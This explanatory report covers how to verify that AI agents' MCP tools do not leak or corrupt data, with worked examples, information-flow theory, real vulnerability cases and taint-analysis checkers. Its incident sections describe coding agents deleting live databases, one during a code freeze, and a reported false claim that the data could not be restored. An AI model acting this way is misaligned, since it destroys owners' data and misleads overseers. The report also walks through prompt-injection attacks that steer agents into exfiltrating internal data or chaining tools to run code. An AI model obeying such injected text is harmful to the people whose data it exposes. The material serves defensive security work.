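# Verifying that the tools of AI agents do not leak or corrupt data

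## What an agent's tools are and what it means to verify them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing actions one after another. The model only produces text, so to read a calendar, query a database or send a message, it has to call a tool, which is ordinary software with a name, a description and a set input format. Developers can restrict an agent to a list of tools chosen in advance, but this does not control what those tools do with the data they receive. Verifying the tools means establishing, by reading code, running tests or proving theorems, that they do not leak or corrupt data. A tool leaks data if it passes the data to a person, program or destination not allowed to have it, and corrupts data if it deletes, overwrites or falsifies the data against the owner's intent.

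### How an agent calls a tool

An agent works in a loop. In each round, the model reads the conversation so far and either answers the user or requests a tool call. The software around the model runs any requested tool and appends the result to the conversation before the next round. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), a mathematical treatment of such agents, represents the conversation as an alternating list of prompts and responses. The model samples each response from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. Many of the prompts after the first come from tools rather than the user, so an early tool result can affect every later round, including the input the model writes for a different tool.

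*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this risk with a made-up example. An agent resolves scheduling conflicts whenever a user edits a calendar. It has three tools: `list_events` lists all events with their details, `update_event` changes an event, and `send_email` sends a message. The user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, tomorrow from 12 to 1 PM. The agent finds a work meeting with Bob at noon and asks whether to move it to 3 PM, and the user agrees. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues about the change, but the email reveals details of the medical appointment. This happens without an attacker or a bug in any of the tools. The user agreed to the new meeting time, not to the wording of the email. The paper also cites a real case in which an agent published data from a private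 code repository.

Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The specification's *Architecture* chapter (Model Context Protocol, 2026) divides the work between a host and one or more servers. The host is the application the user works in. It connects to the model, keeps the full conversation and enforces security rules. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and runs them, either on the user's machine or remotely.

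The host requests the server's list of tools, receives a name, a description and an input format for each, and shows these to the model. When the model picks `send_email` and writes the address and text, the host forwards the request, and the server runs the handler, the code behind that name. The server packs whatever the handler returns into a response, and the host adds that response to the text the model reads. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this last step also passes along things the developer never meant to send, such as error messages and debugging details.

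The model never sees the handler's code, so it has to choose a tool by its name, input format and description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that MCP has no built-in way to check that the description is true. By design, MCP servers are isolated, so none of them can read the whole conversation or look into another server. That isolation does little to protect the calendar agent, because the model reads what the calendar server returns and writes what the mail server sends, so data can pass from one to the other through the model.

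### What a fixed list of tools guarantees

If the agent calls a function that is not on the list, nothing runs. The Model Context Protocol specification's chapter *Tools* (2026) includes "Unknown tool" among the errors that a server returns. The calendar agent therefore cannot call a tool that posts to a website, whatever the model writes.

It is also a narrow one, because a list fixes only names, and the code behind a name can change. Even the names stay fixed only if somebody freezes them at the host, because MCP lets a server change its set of tools over time. The list also does not limit what a handler does besides its advertised job. A handler is an ordinary program, and it can open files and network connections if the machine's permissions allow it. Finally, every call in the calendar example was to an approved tool, but the list does not restrict the inputs the model writes, the order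 in which it calls the tools, or what it does with the results.

### Four ways to fail with approved tools

A tool can leak data because of a defect. Suppose the handler of `update_event` cannot reach the calendar service and returns an error message containing the access token it used. The token is now in the model's context, and quite possibly on a remote model provider's computers, although no code in the handler sends it there. Yan and colleagues argue that developers and reviewers easily overlook such leaks, because the handler simply returns the secret, logs it or includes it in an error.

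A tool's code can also do things that its description omits. Shi and colleagues give the example of a tool described as a weather query, whose code also saves the city to a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. This is hardly a bug, since the developer may have intended all of it, perhaps to personalise later recommendations, but it is hidden from both the model and the user. A version of `send_email` that copied each message to an analytics service would be another example. Shi and colleagues ran an automated checker on 19,200 pairs of description and code from 2,214 MCP servers and found 9.93% of the pairs inconsistent. Most of these tools misrepresented their main function, in particular by promising more than the code delivers, so the share with hidden data flows must be considerably smaller.

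The calendar leak comes from combining two tools that each work correctly. `list_events` has to return event details so that the agent can resolve scheduling conflicts, and `send_email` has to deliver the text it receives. Doshi and colleagues connect this with an older observation that complex systems often fail because features that are safe separately conflict with each other.

Last, the model can corrupt data by calling a working tool incorrectly. For example, it may run `update_event` on the wrong entry and overwrite an important meeting, even though the handler worked as documented.

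The calendar leak could also be counted as a wrong call, since a better-worded email would have avoided it, and the line between the two is not sharp. The useful difference is when a checker can see the problem. A checker can see from the tool list, before the agent runs, that one tool reads private details and another sends text to other people. Whether the model will pick the right calendar entry only becomes clear when it makes the call. Reading the three handlers line by line would not help in either case, because there is nothing wrong in them. The Model Context Protocol recommends that applications show users a tool's input before the call, to avoid malicious or accidental leaks. That might have prevented the calendar leak, provided the user read the email.

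### Stating what the tools must not do

Verification requires a statement of what the system must satisfy. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) separated the policy, which sets out the security requirements, from the system, which can be modeled mathematically. They used "verification" to mean showing that the model satisfies the policy. They added that somebody must also check that the actual code matches the model. Finding out what the users need comes before all of this, and they noted that it is not a mathematical task.

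Doshi and colleagues apply these steps to the calendar agent. They begin with a plain-language requirement that notification emails contain only essential details of the event, and no private information unless the user authorises it. This is too vague for a program to check, so they turn it into a specification: all details of an event are private from people who do not attend it, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and every call to `send_email` must leave out data that is private from the recipient. They could then search a formal model of the agent for violations.

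Checkers often express such rules in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a place where data of interest enters a program, and a sink is a place where that data would do harm. The checker puts a mark, called taint, on data from a source and on whatever the program computes from it. If marked data can reach a sink, there may be a leak. What counts as a sink depends on how much of the system one looks at. Yan and colleagues, who analyse single servers, treat a handler's return value as a sink because it goes to the model. For the calendar agent as a whole, the return value of `list_events` is a source and `send_email` is the sink.

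Taint is a yes-or-no mark, which is too coarse when different people may see different things. A label says more: how secret the data is, or how far one trusts its origin. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the use of such labels back to work by Denning in 1976. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, state the basic rule compactly. Every item x has a label ℓ(x), which is a set of tags, and every destination d has a clearance c(d), which is also a set of tags. Item x may go to destination d only if

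ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d),

that is, only if the clearance contains every tag in the label. With two labels and two destinations, the calendar agent looks like this:

| Item and label | Bob's mailbox, clearance {work} | User's screen, clearance {work, health} |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting with Bob, {work} | allowed | allowed |
| Medical appointment, {health} | refused | allowed |

When a program combines two items, the result gets the tags of both. An email that draws on the meeting and the appointment has the label {work, health}. Bob's clearance does not contain *health*, so the rule blocks the email. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a variant in which the label is the set of people who may read the data, and data may leave only if all recipients are in that set. This works in much the same way, except that combining two items shrinks the set to the people who may read both.

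The model makes this difficult because once `list_events` has returned, the appointment is part of the conversation, and a cautious checker has to assume that it influences everything the model writes from then on. Even a harmless message saying that the meeting moves to 3 PM would get the label {work, health}, and the rule would block it. In the extreme case, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion, every piece of data ends up with every label, and the labels are useless. Blocking harmless messages is a serious problem for the calendar agent, because much of its job is telling people about changes. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, or asking the user to confirm.

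### Noninterference

The flow rule deals with single items. Ideally, it would secure noninterference, a property Goguen and Meseguer defined for systems with several users. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. More precisely, deleting all of the first group's commands from any sequence of commands must leave the second group's output unchanged. The definition also works for kinds of commands. If the commands for writing and deleting a file do not interfere with a user, they cannot change what that user reads from the file, so noninterference also applies to corruption.

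For secret data the comparison is between two runs that differ only in the secret. Write O(p, s) for everything that reaches Bob's mailbox when the public data is p and the secret data is s. Noninterference requires that

O(p, s) = O(p, s′) for all p, s and s′.

Noninterference requires that Bob get the same email whether the calendar agent runs with the appointment as described or with a dentist's appointment at the same hour. If one email mentions treatment and the other mentions teeth, the title affected what he saw, so the agent violates noninterference.

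If the existence of the appointment is secret, and not only its title, then no wording of the email is good enough, because without the appointment the meeting would stay at noon and Bob would get no email. An agent that moves meetings can keep the reason for a move secret, but it can hardly hide that something came up. Garby and colleagues give a starker example, in which a program sends a fixed message only when an account balance exceeds some threshold. The message contains no figures, but its arrival discloses something about the balance.

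A single test run cannot establish noninterference. Suppose a tester runs the agent once, and Bob's email explains that the meeting moves "for personal reasons". To know whether those words depend on the secret, the tester would need to know how the email would have read with a different appointment, which the run does not show. Finkbeiner (2025) explains in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* that information flow cannot be judged from individual executions, only from the relationship between several. Properties that relate several executions are called hyperproperties.

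Noninterference is much easier to refute than to establish. As *Hypercontracts* (2021) explains, two runs refute it if they start from the same public data and end with different public results. Two runs that agree prove little, because they cover only two values of the secret. Even with the rest of the calendar fixed, a 20-character title made up of 26 letters and the space has about 4 × 10²⁸ possible values. Nobody can test them all, so establishing noninterference requires an argument about the code.

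Language models complicate the comparison further because the same prompt can produce different replies, so two emails may differ only by chance. Garby and colleagues therefore require that, for an agent that always finishes, Bob be just as likely to receive any given email with one secret as with the other. One mismatched pair of emails no longer shows that an agent fails the requirement, so a tester has to repeat both runs many times. Like most guarantees of this type, their definition also permits whatever an observer might learn from whether a run finishes.

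### Permissions and the confused deputy

A more modest kind of protection is to give programs few permissions. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: every program and every user should have only the permissions the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. For the calendar agent, it could mean that `send_email` may write only to people who attend the event in question. The leak would still happen, because Bob attends the meeting and the agent needs all three of its tools. Each permission is justified, but the harm comes from how data moves between the tools, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends labels in addition to least privilege.

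Permissions also cause trouble when a program holds them from more than one party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computing time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost. The compiler was acting partly on the user's authority and partly on its own, and it had no way to specify which it was using for a given file.

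"The Confused Deputy" by Norm Hardy describes a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory and overwrote a billing file there when a user named that file as the output file. An MCP server that holds broad credentials and runs whatever calls the model makes can be misused in a similar way, especially if the model has just read text written by a stranger. Hardy says the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler permission to write in that directory. A reviewer's approval of a tool's code therefore covers only the permissions the tool had at the time.

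## Reported failures of approved tools

All four kinds of failure have occurred in tools that people had good reason to trust. Several came from the MCP project, and others from companies such as Google and Asana. Researchers found many of the flaws before anyone is known to have exploited them, but in some cases customers lost data or lost control over who could see it.

### Defects in the MCP project's own servers

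The MCP project publishes reference servers, which developers can run as they are or copy. Its filesystem server lets an agent read and write files in directories that the user has allowed, but two flaws in that restriction became public in July 2025. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), a path outside the allowed directories could pass the check if it began with the same characters as an allowed one. A user who had allowed a folder called `work` might therefore have also exposed a neighbouring folder called `work-private`. The other flaw, described in NVD's *CVE-2025-53109 Detail* (2025), involved symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. A link inside an allowed directory could lead the server to a file outside it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the link flaw (GCVE, 2025), but it made that record on the day the flaw became public,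 when attackers had had little time to exploit it.

Anthropic also maintains a reference server for git, the program most developers use to record the history of their code. The security company Cyata reported three flaws in this server in June 2025. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an attacker could use them to read or delete arbitrary files and, under certain conditions, to run code. The attacker would not need access to the victim's machine, only prompt injection, which is text in a web page or a project's documentation that the model follows as if it were an instruction. A fourth flaw became public in February 2026.

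In all six cases, a handler accepted an input without checking it properly:

| Flaw | What the server failed to check | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53110 | whether a path that starts like an allowed directory is inside it | filesystem server 2025.7.1 |
| CVE-2025-53109 | where a link in an allowed directory leads | filesystem server 2025.7.1 |
| CVE-2025-68143 | where `git_init` creates a repository | git server 2025.9.25, without this tool |
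| CVE-2025-68144 | whether git would read an input to `git_diff` or `git_checkout` as a command option | git server 2025.12.18, which rejects such inputs |
| CVE-2025-68145 | whether a call stays inside the one repository the user chose | git server 2025.12.18, which compares the paths |
| CVE-2026-27735 | whether files given to `git_add` are inside the repository | git server 2026.1.14 |

CVE-2025-68145 is perhaps the most troubling of these because it affected users who had restricted the tool as well as approved it. The git server had an option to confine it to a single repository, but it did not check later calls against that setting. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* report that the December 2025 version fixed this. Yet `git_add`, which selects files for the next saved version of a project, still accepted files from outside the repository, so private files could have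 left the machine with the next upload. Judging by the version numbers, which are dates, users who updated promptly still had this second flaw for about four weeks.

According to TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws*, there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the three flaws Cyata reported. The flaws may still exist in other servers. Cyata's chief executive, Shahar Tal, pointed out that developers are expected to copy this one, and fixing the original does not fix the copies.

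### One mistake in five organisations

The same type of flaw can appear in many places without being copied. Stanciuc reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (2026) that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang all had to fix server-side request forgery in their MCP servers. In this type of flaw, a tool contacts a web address supplied by the agent without checking where it leads. A server inside an organisation's network can often reach internal systems that outsiders cannot, so whoever steers the agent can reach them too.

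The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported all five flaws. In May 2026 he had predicted that teams that shared no code or owner would make this mistake, and he regards the five cases as confirmation. They are decent evidence that the mistake is easy to make. Estimating how common it is would require knowing how many servers he examined, and he was presumably looking for this flaw in particular.

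Google's flaw, rated 8.0 out of 10 for severity, affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of its MCP Toolbox for Databases. Google fixed it by limiting the network addresses that the server may contact. Mohiuddin reports that JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documentation, and only one of them checked addresses against a list of allowed domains. The other fetched any address it received. The bank had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so a review of Amazon's version would not have revealed this flaw. Mohiuddin added that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still had open findings in October 2026.

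Contentful, which makes software for managing website content, had a related problem. Two of its tools let the model choose which computer to contact, and the server attached its own access token to every request without checking the destination. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Contentful/Mcp-Tools package*, an attacker could redirect the token to their own computer. Source code checkers can often find such missing checks if they are given the relevant code. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes a flaw in the official library for writing MCP programs in Python. It allowed a malicious server to redirect a login exchange and steal the credentials. Developers who used the library inherited the flaw even though it was not in their own code. The project fixed it in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0.

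### Customer data at Asana and Mittwald

Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could query their data from AI applications. A bug in the server potentially let users see data belonging to other organisations. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reported that this data included task details, comments and uploaded files, and Asana estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected. No attacker had broken in. The security company UpGuard believes the bug was there from the first release. Asana discovered it on 4 June, took the server offline, fixed the code and notified customers on 16 June.

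Asana gave no details of the coding error in its incident report, according to Lyons, who covered the case for The Register. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a code review or a simple test with two customer accounts would have caught it. A test with one account would have missed it, because the fault appears only when one customer receives another's data.

Unlike Asana's accidental exposure of data, the breach at the German web host Mittwald was a deliberate attack. Mittwald ran an MCP server that let customers connect AI assistants to mStudio, its interface for managing their websites. An attacker tested a flaw in this server on 21 October 2026 and exploited it on 27 October. According to Martin's *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (2026), the attacker had compromised 56 customer projects by the time Mittwald noticed on 4 November.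 Mittwald's managing director believes the attacker used AI, because some steps in the logs were only seconds apart, but ordinary scripts can also run that fast.

The attacker obtained session tokens, temporary keys that identify a logged-in user. Each token gave access to every project its user could reach. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, reported that the company revoked all tokens, blocked customers' API keys as a precaution and found no sign that anyone had published customer data. The MCP server was still offline on 13 November, and Mittwald had not yet explained what the flaw was or whether it was in its own code. Cornelißen advises people who use similar services to restrict tokens to single projects or read-only access, where the provider allows it. This follows the principle of least privilege and helps even against undiscovered flaws.

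### Tools that changed after approval

A package called postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial delivery service. It worked as users expected until version 1.0.16, when its developer added a line that sent a hidden copy of every message to an address the developer controlled. This is the same problem as with `send_email` in the calendar example, except that here the copying was theft. According to Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem*, the package had 1,500 downloads a week, and the copied mail included password resets, invoices and confidential documents.

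Techzine also reported that the copying went on for months, which does not fit the dates in other accounts. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to two days later. OSV's public record of the malicious package, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed on 26 September. The copying probably went on for days rather than months before it became public, though it could continue wherever the package remained installed.

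The package's name was also misleading. Postmark told The Stack that it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package". Checking who published it would therefore have given users a good reason to reject it, but reading the code of an earlier version would not have. After the security company Koi contacted the developer, the package disappeared from npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. Users still had to remove their copies and replace any passwords or keys that had passed through their email.

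Checking the publisher fails when an attacker takes over the genuine package. This happened in November 2025 to the MCP server package of Postman, a developer software company unrelated to Postmark. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) attributes the compromise to a worm, a self-spreading program, that was moving through npm and stealing access tokens. Because the package had the right name and publisher, only comparing the new code with the approved version could have revealed the change before it ran.

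### Tools that fail together

The flaws in the git server became more serious if an agent also had the filesystem server. Cyata showed that an attacker who steered such an agent could use one server to prepare files and the other to run code from them. The company called the two servers a "toxic combination" because each might look safe on its own. That description slightly understates the git server's own defects, since Anthropic's repairs to that server were enough to stop the attack.

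Researchers at the security company Cato demonstrated an attack on Atlassian, whose software many companies use for support requests (summarised in Willison, 2025). This case is closer to the calendar leak. An outsider submits a support ticket that contains a prompt injection. When an employee asks an agent to deal with the ticket, the agent follows the hidden instruction with the employee's permissions. Even if no single handler is faulty, the agent copies internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

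This was a demonstration, and nobody is known to have lost data through it. In a note to customers on the risks of MCP, Atlassian listed precautions and called connecting such programs to its products "a customer-elected action". That leaves customers to judge which tools are safe together. There is less public evidence of this kind of failure than of defects. One possible reason is that real leaks are hard to notice, since the logs would show only approved tools operating normally.

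### Deletions by working tools

Deletions are much easier to notice. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out the agent (Nolan, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, 2025). The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The database tool carried out a command that the agent should not have given, and there is no sign that the tool malfunctioned.

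Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. According to NDTV, it also worked on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing the code. Separating the databases is the stronger safeguard because it keeps mistaken commands from reaching customers' data without relying on the model's judgment. According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduced, Replit first told him that the database could not be restored, but the restoration then worked. If he had believed the first answer, he might have lost the data permanently.

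Such accidents have continued with more capable models. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026). In July, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test copy, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026). TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the files.

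In what may have been the most expensive loss, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of an entire season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, 2026). The agent had access to the production server, and months of work were lost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The evidence for these later cases is weaker than for Replit's, which the company confirmed. Press accounts of the lost files and the lost season are qualified with "allegedly" or "reportedly". Still, the pattern is plausible, and in several cases the obvious precaution was to keep the agent away from the only good copy.

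### Why the cases give no failure rate

Approval by a reputable party has not prevented any of the four kinds of failure. A careful buyer would probably have accepted the git server because it was an official example, Asana's server because Asana ran it, and the compromised Postman package because it came from the right publisher.

The reported cases do not show how often approved tools fail, because calculating a failure rate also requires the total number of agents or tool calls. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, a company that sells data security, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That number would be alarming among a thousand agents but negligible among a billion tool calls. Larger surveys do not necessarily provide a failure rate either. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security company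 Ox Security found shortcomings in an analysis of more than 15,000 MCP servers, but a server can have a shortcoming without having leaked data.

The public cases are also a skewed sample. Researchers have more reason to examine an official server than an obscure one, so the published flaws in Anthropic's git server are not evidence that it is worse than servers nobody has examined. Victims notice a missing database within minutes, whereas Asana's bug went unnoticed for a month, and some leaks are presumably never discovered. Companies also choose how much to disclose. Estimating how many tools are flawed requires picking tools without regard to known incidents and examining the code of each one.

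## Finding leaks and unsafe inputs in a tool's source code

Examining the code of thousands of tools is only practical if most of the work is automated. Static analysis is the automated examination of a program's code without running it. The usual method for finding leaks and unsafe inputs is static taint analysis, which searches the code for paths from a source to a sink.

The method suits tools because most of their known flaws involve data arriving somewhere without a proper check. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% of 53 reported flaws in 45 MCP servers were of this type. The sample includes only flaws reported by February 2026, so that share may partly reflect what researchers look for.

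*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) presents MCP-BiFlow, a static taint checker for MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. It follows data from the model's input to the operations a tool performs, and from outside content back to the model.

### Finding the code behind each tool

Before a checker can follow any data, it has to find the handler that runs when the model calls a given tool. This can be hard because developers connect tools to handlers in many ways. Hou and colleagues looked through 100 Python projects and 100 in JavaScript or TypeScript. In 54 of the Python projects, a line directly above a function declared it to be a tool. In JavaScript and TypeScript, the most common arrangement (44 projects) was a general function that receives every call and forwards it according to the tool's name. Another 44 projects across the two groups used custom or mixed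 arrangements, or had none that the researchers' quick pass could match.

MCP-BiFlow recognises 10 ways of announcing a tool and 16 ways of forwarding a call. For each tool it records a triple ⟨t, h, r⟩, where t is the tool's name, h is its handler and r is the branch of the forwarding code that leads to the handler. The branch matters when tools share a forwarding function. Suppose the calendar server has one function that forwards calls to either `list_events` or `update_event`. A checker that ignored the branches could combine the input of one tool with the operations of the other and report a path that no call can take.

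Hou and colleagues measured what this step contributes by switching it off and comparing the results on findings they had already reviewed. The number of confirmed findings fell from 424 to 287, so about a third of them depended on knowing how MCP servers connect tools to code.

### Following data through the program

MCP-BiFlow next marks the sources and sinks for each direction:

| Direction | Source | Sink |
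|---|---|---|
| Model to tool | S_req: the arguments of the call | K_op: a sensitive operation, such as running a command, opening a file, querying a database or contacting a web address |
| Tool to model | S_ext: content from outside, such as a web page, a file or another program's output | K_ret: the handler's return value |

Some arguments don't need to be marked as untrusted. If a calendar tool accepts only "day", "week" or "month" for the period to display, an attacker gains nothing by choosing among them. MCP-BiFlow handles clear cases with fixed rules and uses a language model for unclear ones. When it identified sources without the language model, confirmed findings fell from 424 to 324.

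The marks then spread by a handful of rules:

- Assigning a marked value to a variable marks the variable.
- Storing a marked value in a field of an object marks the field, and reading the field later marks whatever receives the value.
- Passing a marked value to a function marks the function's parameter.
- If a function returns a marked value, the variable that receives the result gets the mark.
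- Building a larger object, such as a response, from a marked value marks the whole object.

With these rules, the checker can follow an argument through several helper functions and files. A text search for dangerous commands would find them but could not show whether an outsider controls their input.

MCP-BiFlow works from both ends. Write Rᶠ(S) for everything that data from the sources S can reach, and Rᵇ(K) for everything that can contribute to the sinks K. The suspicious parts of the program are those in both sets:

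I_op = Rᶠ(S_req) ∩ Rᵇ(K_op)

I_ret = Rᶠ(S_ext) ∩ Rᵇ(K_ret)

For example, I_op excludes a command whose text the developer hardcoded, because no argument reaches it, even though it contributes to a sink. The checker also requires what remains to form a connected path from a source to a sink.

The last step is to discard paths on which the program checks the data effectively. A strict list of permitted values is enough, and so is a database query that keeps the input separate from the command. For file paths, the program has to work out the file's true location and confirm that it is inside the allowed directory. The MCP project's filesystem server checked file paths but accepted any that began with the right characters. A checker therefore has to judge whether a check works, and MCP-BiFlow again uses a language model when its fixed rules can't decide. In the experiment, this use of the model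 added no confirmed findings, but it raised the number of false findings that MCP-BiFlow rejected from 67 to 133.

### A web-fetching tool in both directions

Hou and colleagues illustrate the method with `fetch_html`, a real tool that downloads a web page for the model. In simplified form, its code does this:

```
fetch_html(arguments):
    url = arguments.url
    if is_private(url): stop with an error
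    response = fetch(url)
    html = response.text()
    html = shorten(html)
    return html
```

For data going from the model to the tool, the source is `arguments.url`. The first assignment passes the mark to `url`, which then reaches the sink, `fetch(url)`. A dangerous address would result in server-side request forgery, the flaw that Google and JPMorgan had to fix.

Between the source and the sink, the code rejects private addresses, which usually belong to machines on an internal network. MCP-BiFlow keeps the mark on `url` after this check, because the check does not change the text. It records the check and later determines whether the check stops an attacker.

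Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages into plain text with simple formatting, accepted private addresses until a contributor added a check to refuse them. According to Shi, Fu and colleagues, a user then pointed out that the check was minimal and that attackers could bypass it in the same ways as in the project the check came from. A checker that treated any address check as sufficient would have declared the tool safe.

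MCP-BiFlow checks the other direction by tracing backwards from the return value. The returned `html` comes from `shorten`, which received it from `response.text()`, the content of an outside web page. So there is a path from the web page to the model.

This path is needed for a web-fetching tool to be useful, so it is hardly a defect, but it lets anyone who can write on the page put text in front of the model, including a prompt injection. No repair to the handler can prevent this, so the agent's developer has to treat everything `fetch_html` returns as untrusted. The same applies to `list_events` if strangers can send the user invitations.

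Outside content can also do damage before the model reads it. Hou and colleagues found that a server for searching security reports downloaded a report and executed part of the response as code. Anyone who controlled the response could have run code on the server, even if the model's request was harmless.

### How many known flaws the checkers find

To test MCP-BiFlow, Hou and colleagues collected 32 confirmed flaws from public advisories and ran five checkers on the affected servers:

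| Checker | Type | Flaws found, of 32 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-BiFlow | taint analysis designed for MCP | 30 | 94% |
| MCPScan | MCP rules with review by a language model | 11 | 34% |
| Snyk Code | commercial checker with some support for MCP | 10 | 31% |
| Semgrep | general rules for suspicious code | 8 | 25% |
| CodeQL | general queries about a program's structure | 1 | 3% |

The 32 cases include all six flaws in the MCP project's filesystem and git servers, and MCP-BiFlow found all six. Semgrep and Snyk Code found the two in the filesystem server. No checker except MCP-BiFlow found any of the four in the git server, although MCPScan was not built to cover that kind of case.

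CodeQL did badly because its standard queries do not treat a tool's arguments as coming from outside. Its underlying method is not at fault, since other researchers have built a specialised MCP checker on top of CodeQL. A general checker that an organisation already runs on its code may therefore not handle MCP correctly.

The test measures recall but not precision, because every server in it has a flaw. A program that labeled all software unsafe would score 32 out of 32. The sample is also small, so even if the 32 cases were a random draw from all such flaws, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 98%. They were not a random draw, since they came from public advisories, and Hou and colleagues assembled the test for their own checker. MCP-BiFlow may do worse on flaws unlike those already reported.

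### Scanning 15,452 repositories

Hou and colleagues then ran MCP-BiFlow on 15,452 public code repositories that appeared to contain MCP servers, and reviewed the most serious results by hand. After merging near-duplicates, they had 549 clusters of suspected flaws in 424 servers. They confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers.

The reviewers rejected 216 clusters in the first round, and their reasons show where taint analysis goes wrong. In 122 of these clusters, the user's input reached a web request but did not control where the request went. In another 53, the destination was fixed or came from the server's configuration. In 21, the program's own checks prevented command injection. A taint mark shows only that an argument influences an operation, not how, and letting a user control a search term in a web address is much less dangerous than letting them control the address itself.

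About one cluster in five survived the final review. Hou and colleagues say this fraction is not an estimate of precision, because they set the checker to report generously and then applied strict standards before disclosing anything. Some of the rejected clusters could be real flaws that did not meet those standards.

Of the 118 confirmed paths, 111 led to functions that run commands or code, five to database queries and two to web requests. The scan mostly found unsafe inputs rather than direct leaks. The difference may not matter much to the data's owner, because someone who can run commands on a server can usually read, change or delete whatever the server can.

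One confirmed flaw was in a text editor for agents. When the model asked to view a folder, the tool inserted the folder's path into a system command after checking only that the path was absolute. An attacker who influenced the path could run other commands, which a user would not expect from a tool for viewing files.

### Secrets that leave through return values and logs

In most software, data leaves through explicit instructions to send it, so a reviewer can start by looking for network requests. An MCP handler can leak data without making one, because the server passes on whatever the handler returns. In Python, a developer turns an ordinary function into a handler by putting the line `@mcp.tool` above it. If that function looks up a customer and returns the complete record, including a password field that the developer forgot to remove, the server passes on the password too.

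Error messages can take the same route, as the access token did in the `update_event` example, but log lines take a different one. Developers log the details of each call, which may include credentials, because they cannot otherwise see what an agent is doing. The log stays on the machine after the call ends, and a company's log-collection system may copy it to places where many more people can read it.

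Yan and colleagues designed MCPPrivacyDetector, the checker built on CodeQL, to find such leaks. It first looks for names that suggest secrets or personal details, such as `password`, `api_key` or `email`. It then removes misleading matches such as `tokens_used`, which normally counts the units of text a model has processed, not access tokens. Finally, it uses taint analysis to check whether the remaining data can reach a log, a return value or an outbound request.

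Yan and colleagues ran it on 10,655 MCP servers in five programming languages. It found private information in 6,657 of them and flagged 1,317 (12.4% of all the servers) for leaking it. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed leaks in 192, so the flags are fairly reliable by their own definition of a leak. They also report that they observed no missed leaks, but this is uninformative if they checked only flagged servers, because missed leaks would be in the others.

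The 12.4% mostly reflects logging. A server can break several of the checker's six rules, and the numbers were as follows:

| What the rule looks for | Servers |
|---|---|
| Passwords, keys or tokens in logs or printed output | 1,110 |
| Personal details in logs or printed output | 628 |
| Secrets written directly into the code | 293 |
| Sensitive values reaching a return value or an outbound request | 43 |
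| Code that reads a sensitive file | 18 |
| Contents of a sensitive file reaching a return value or an outbound request | 10 |

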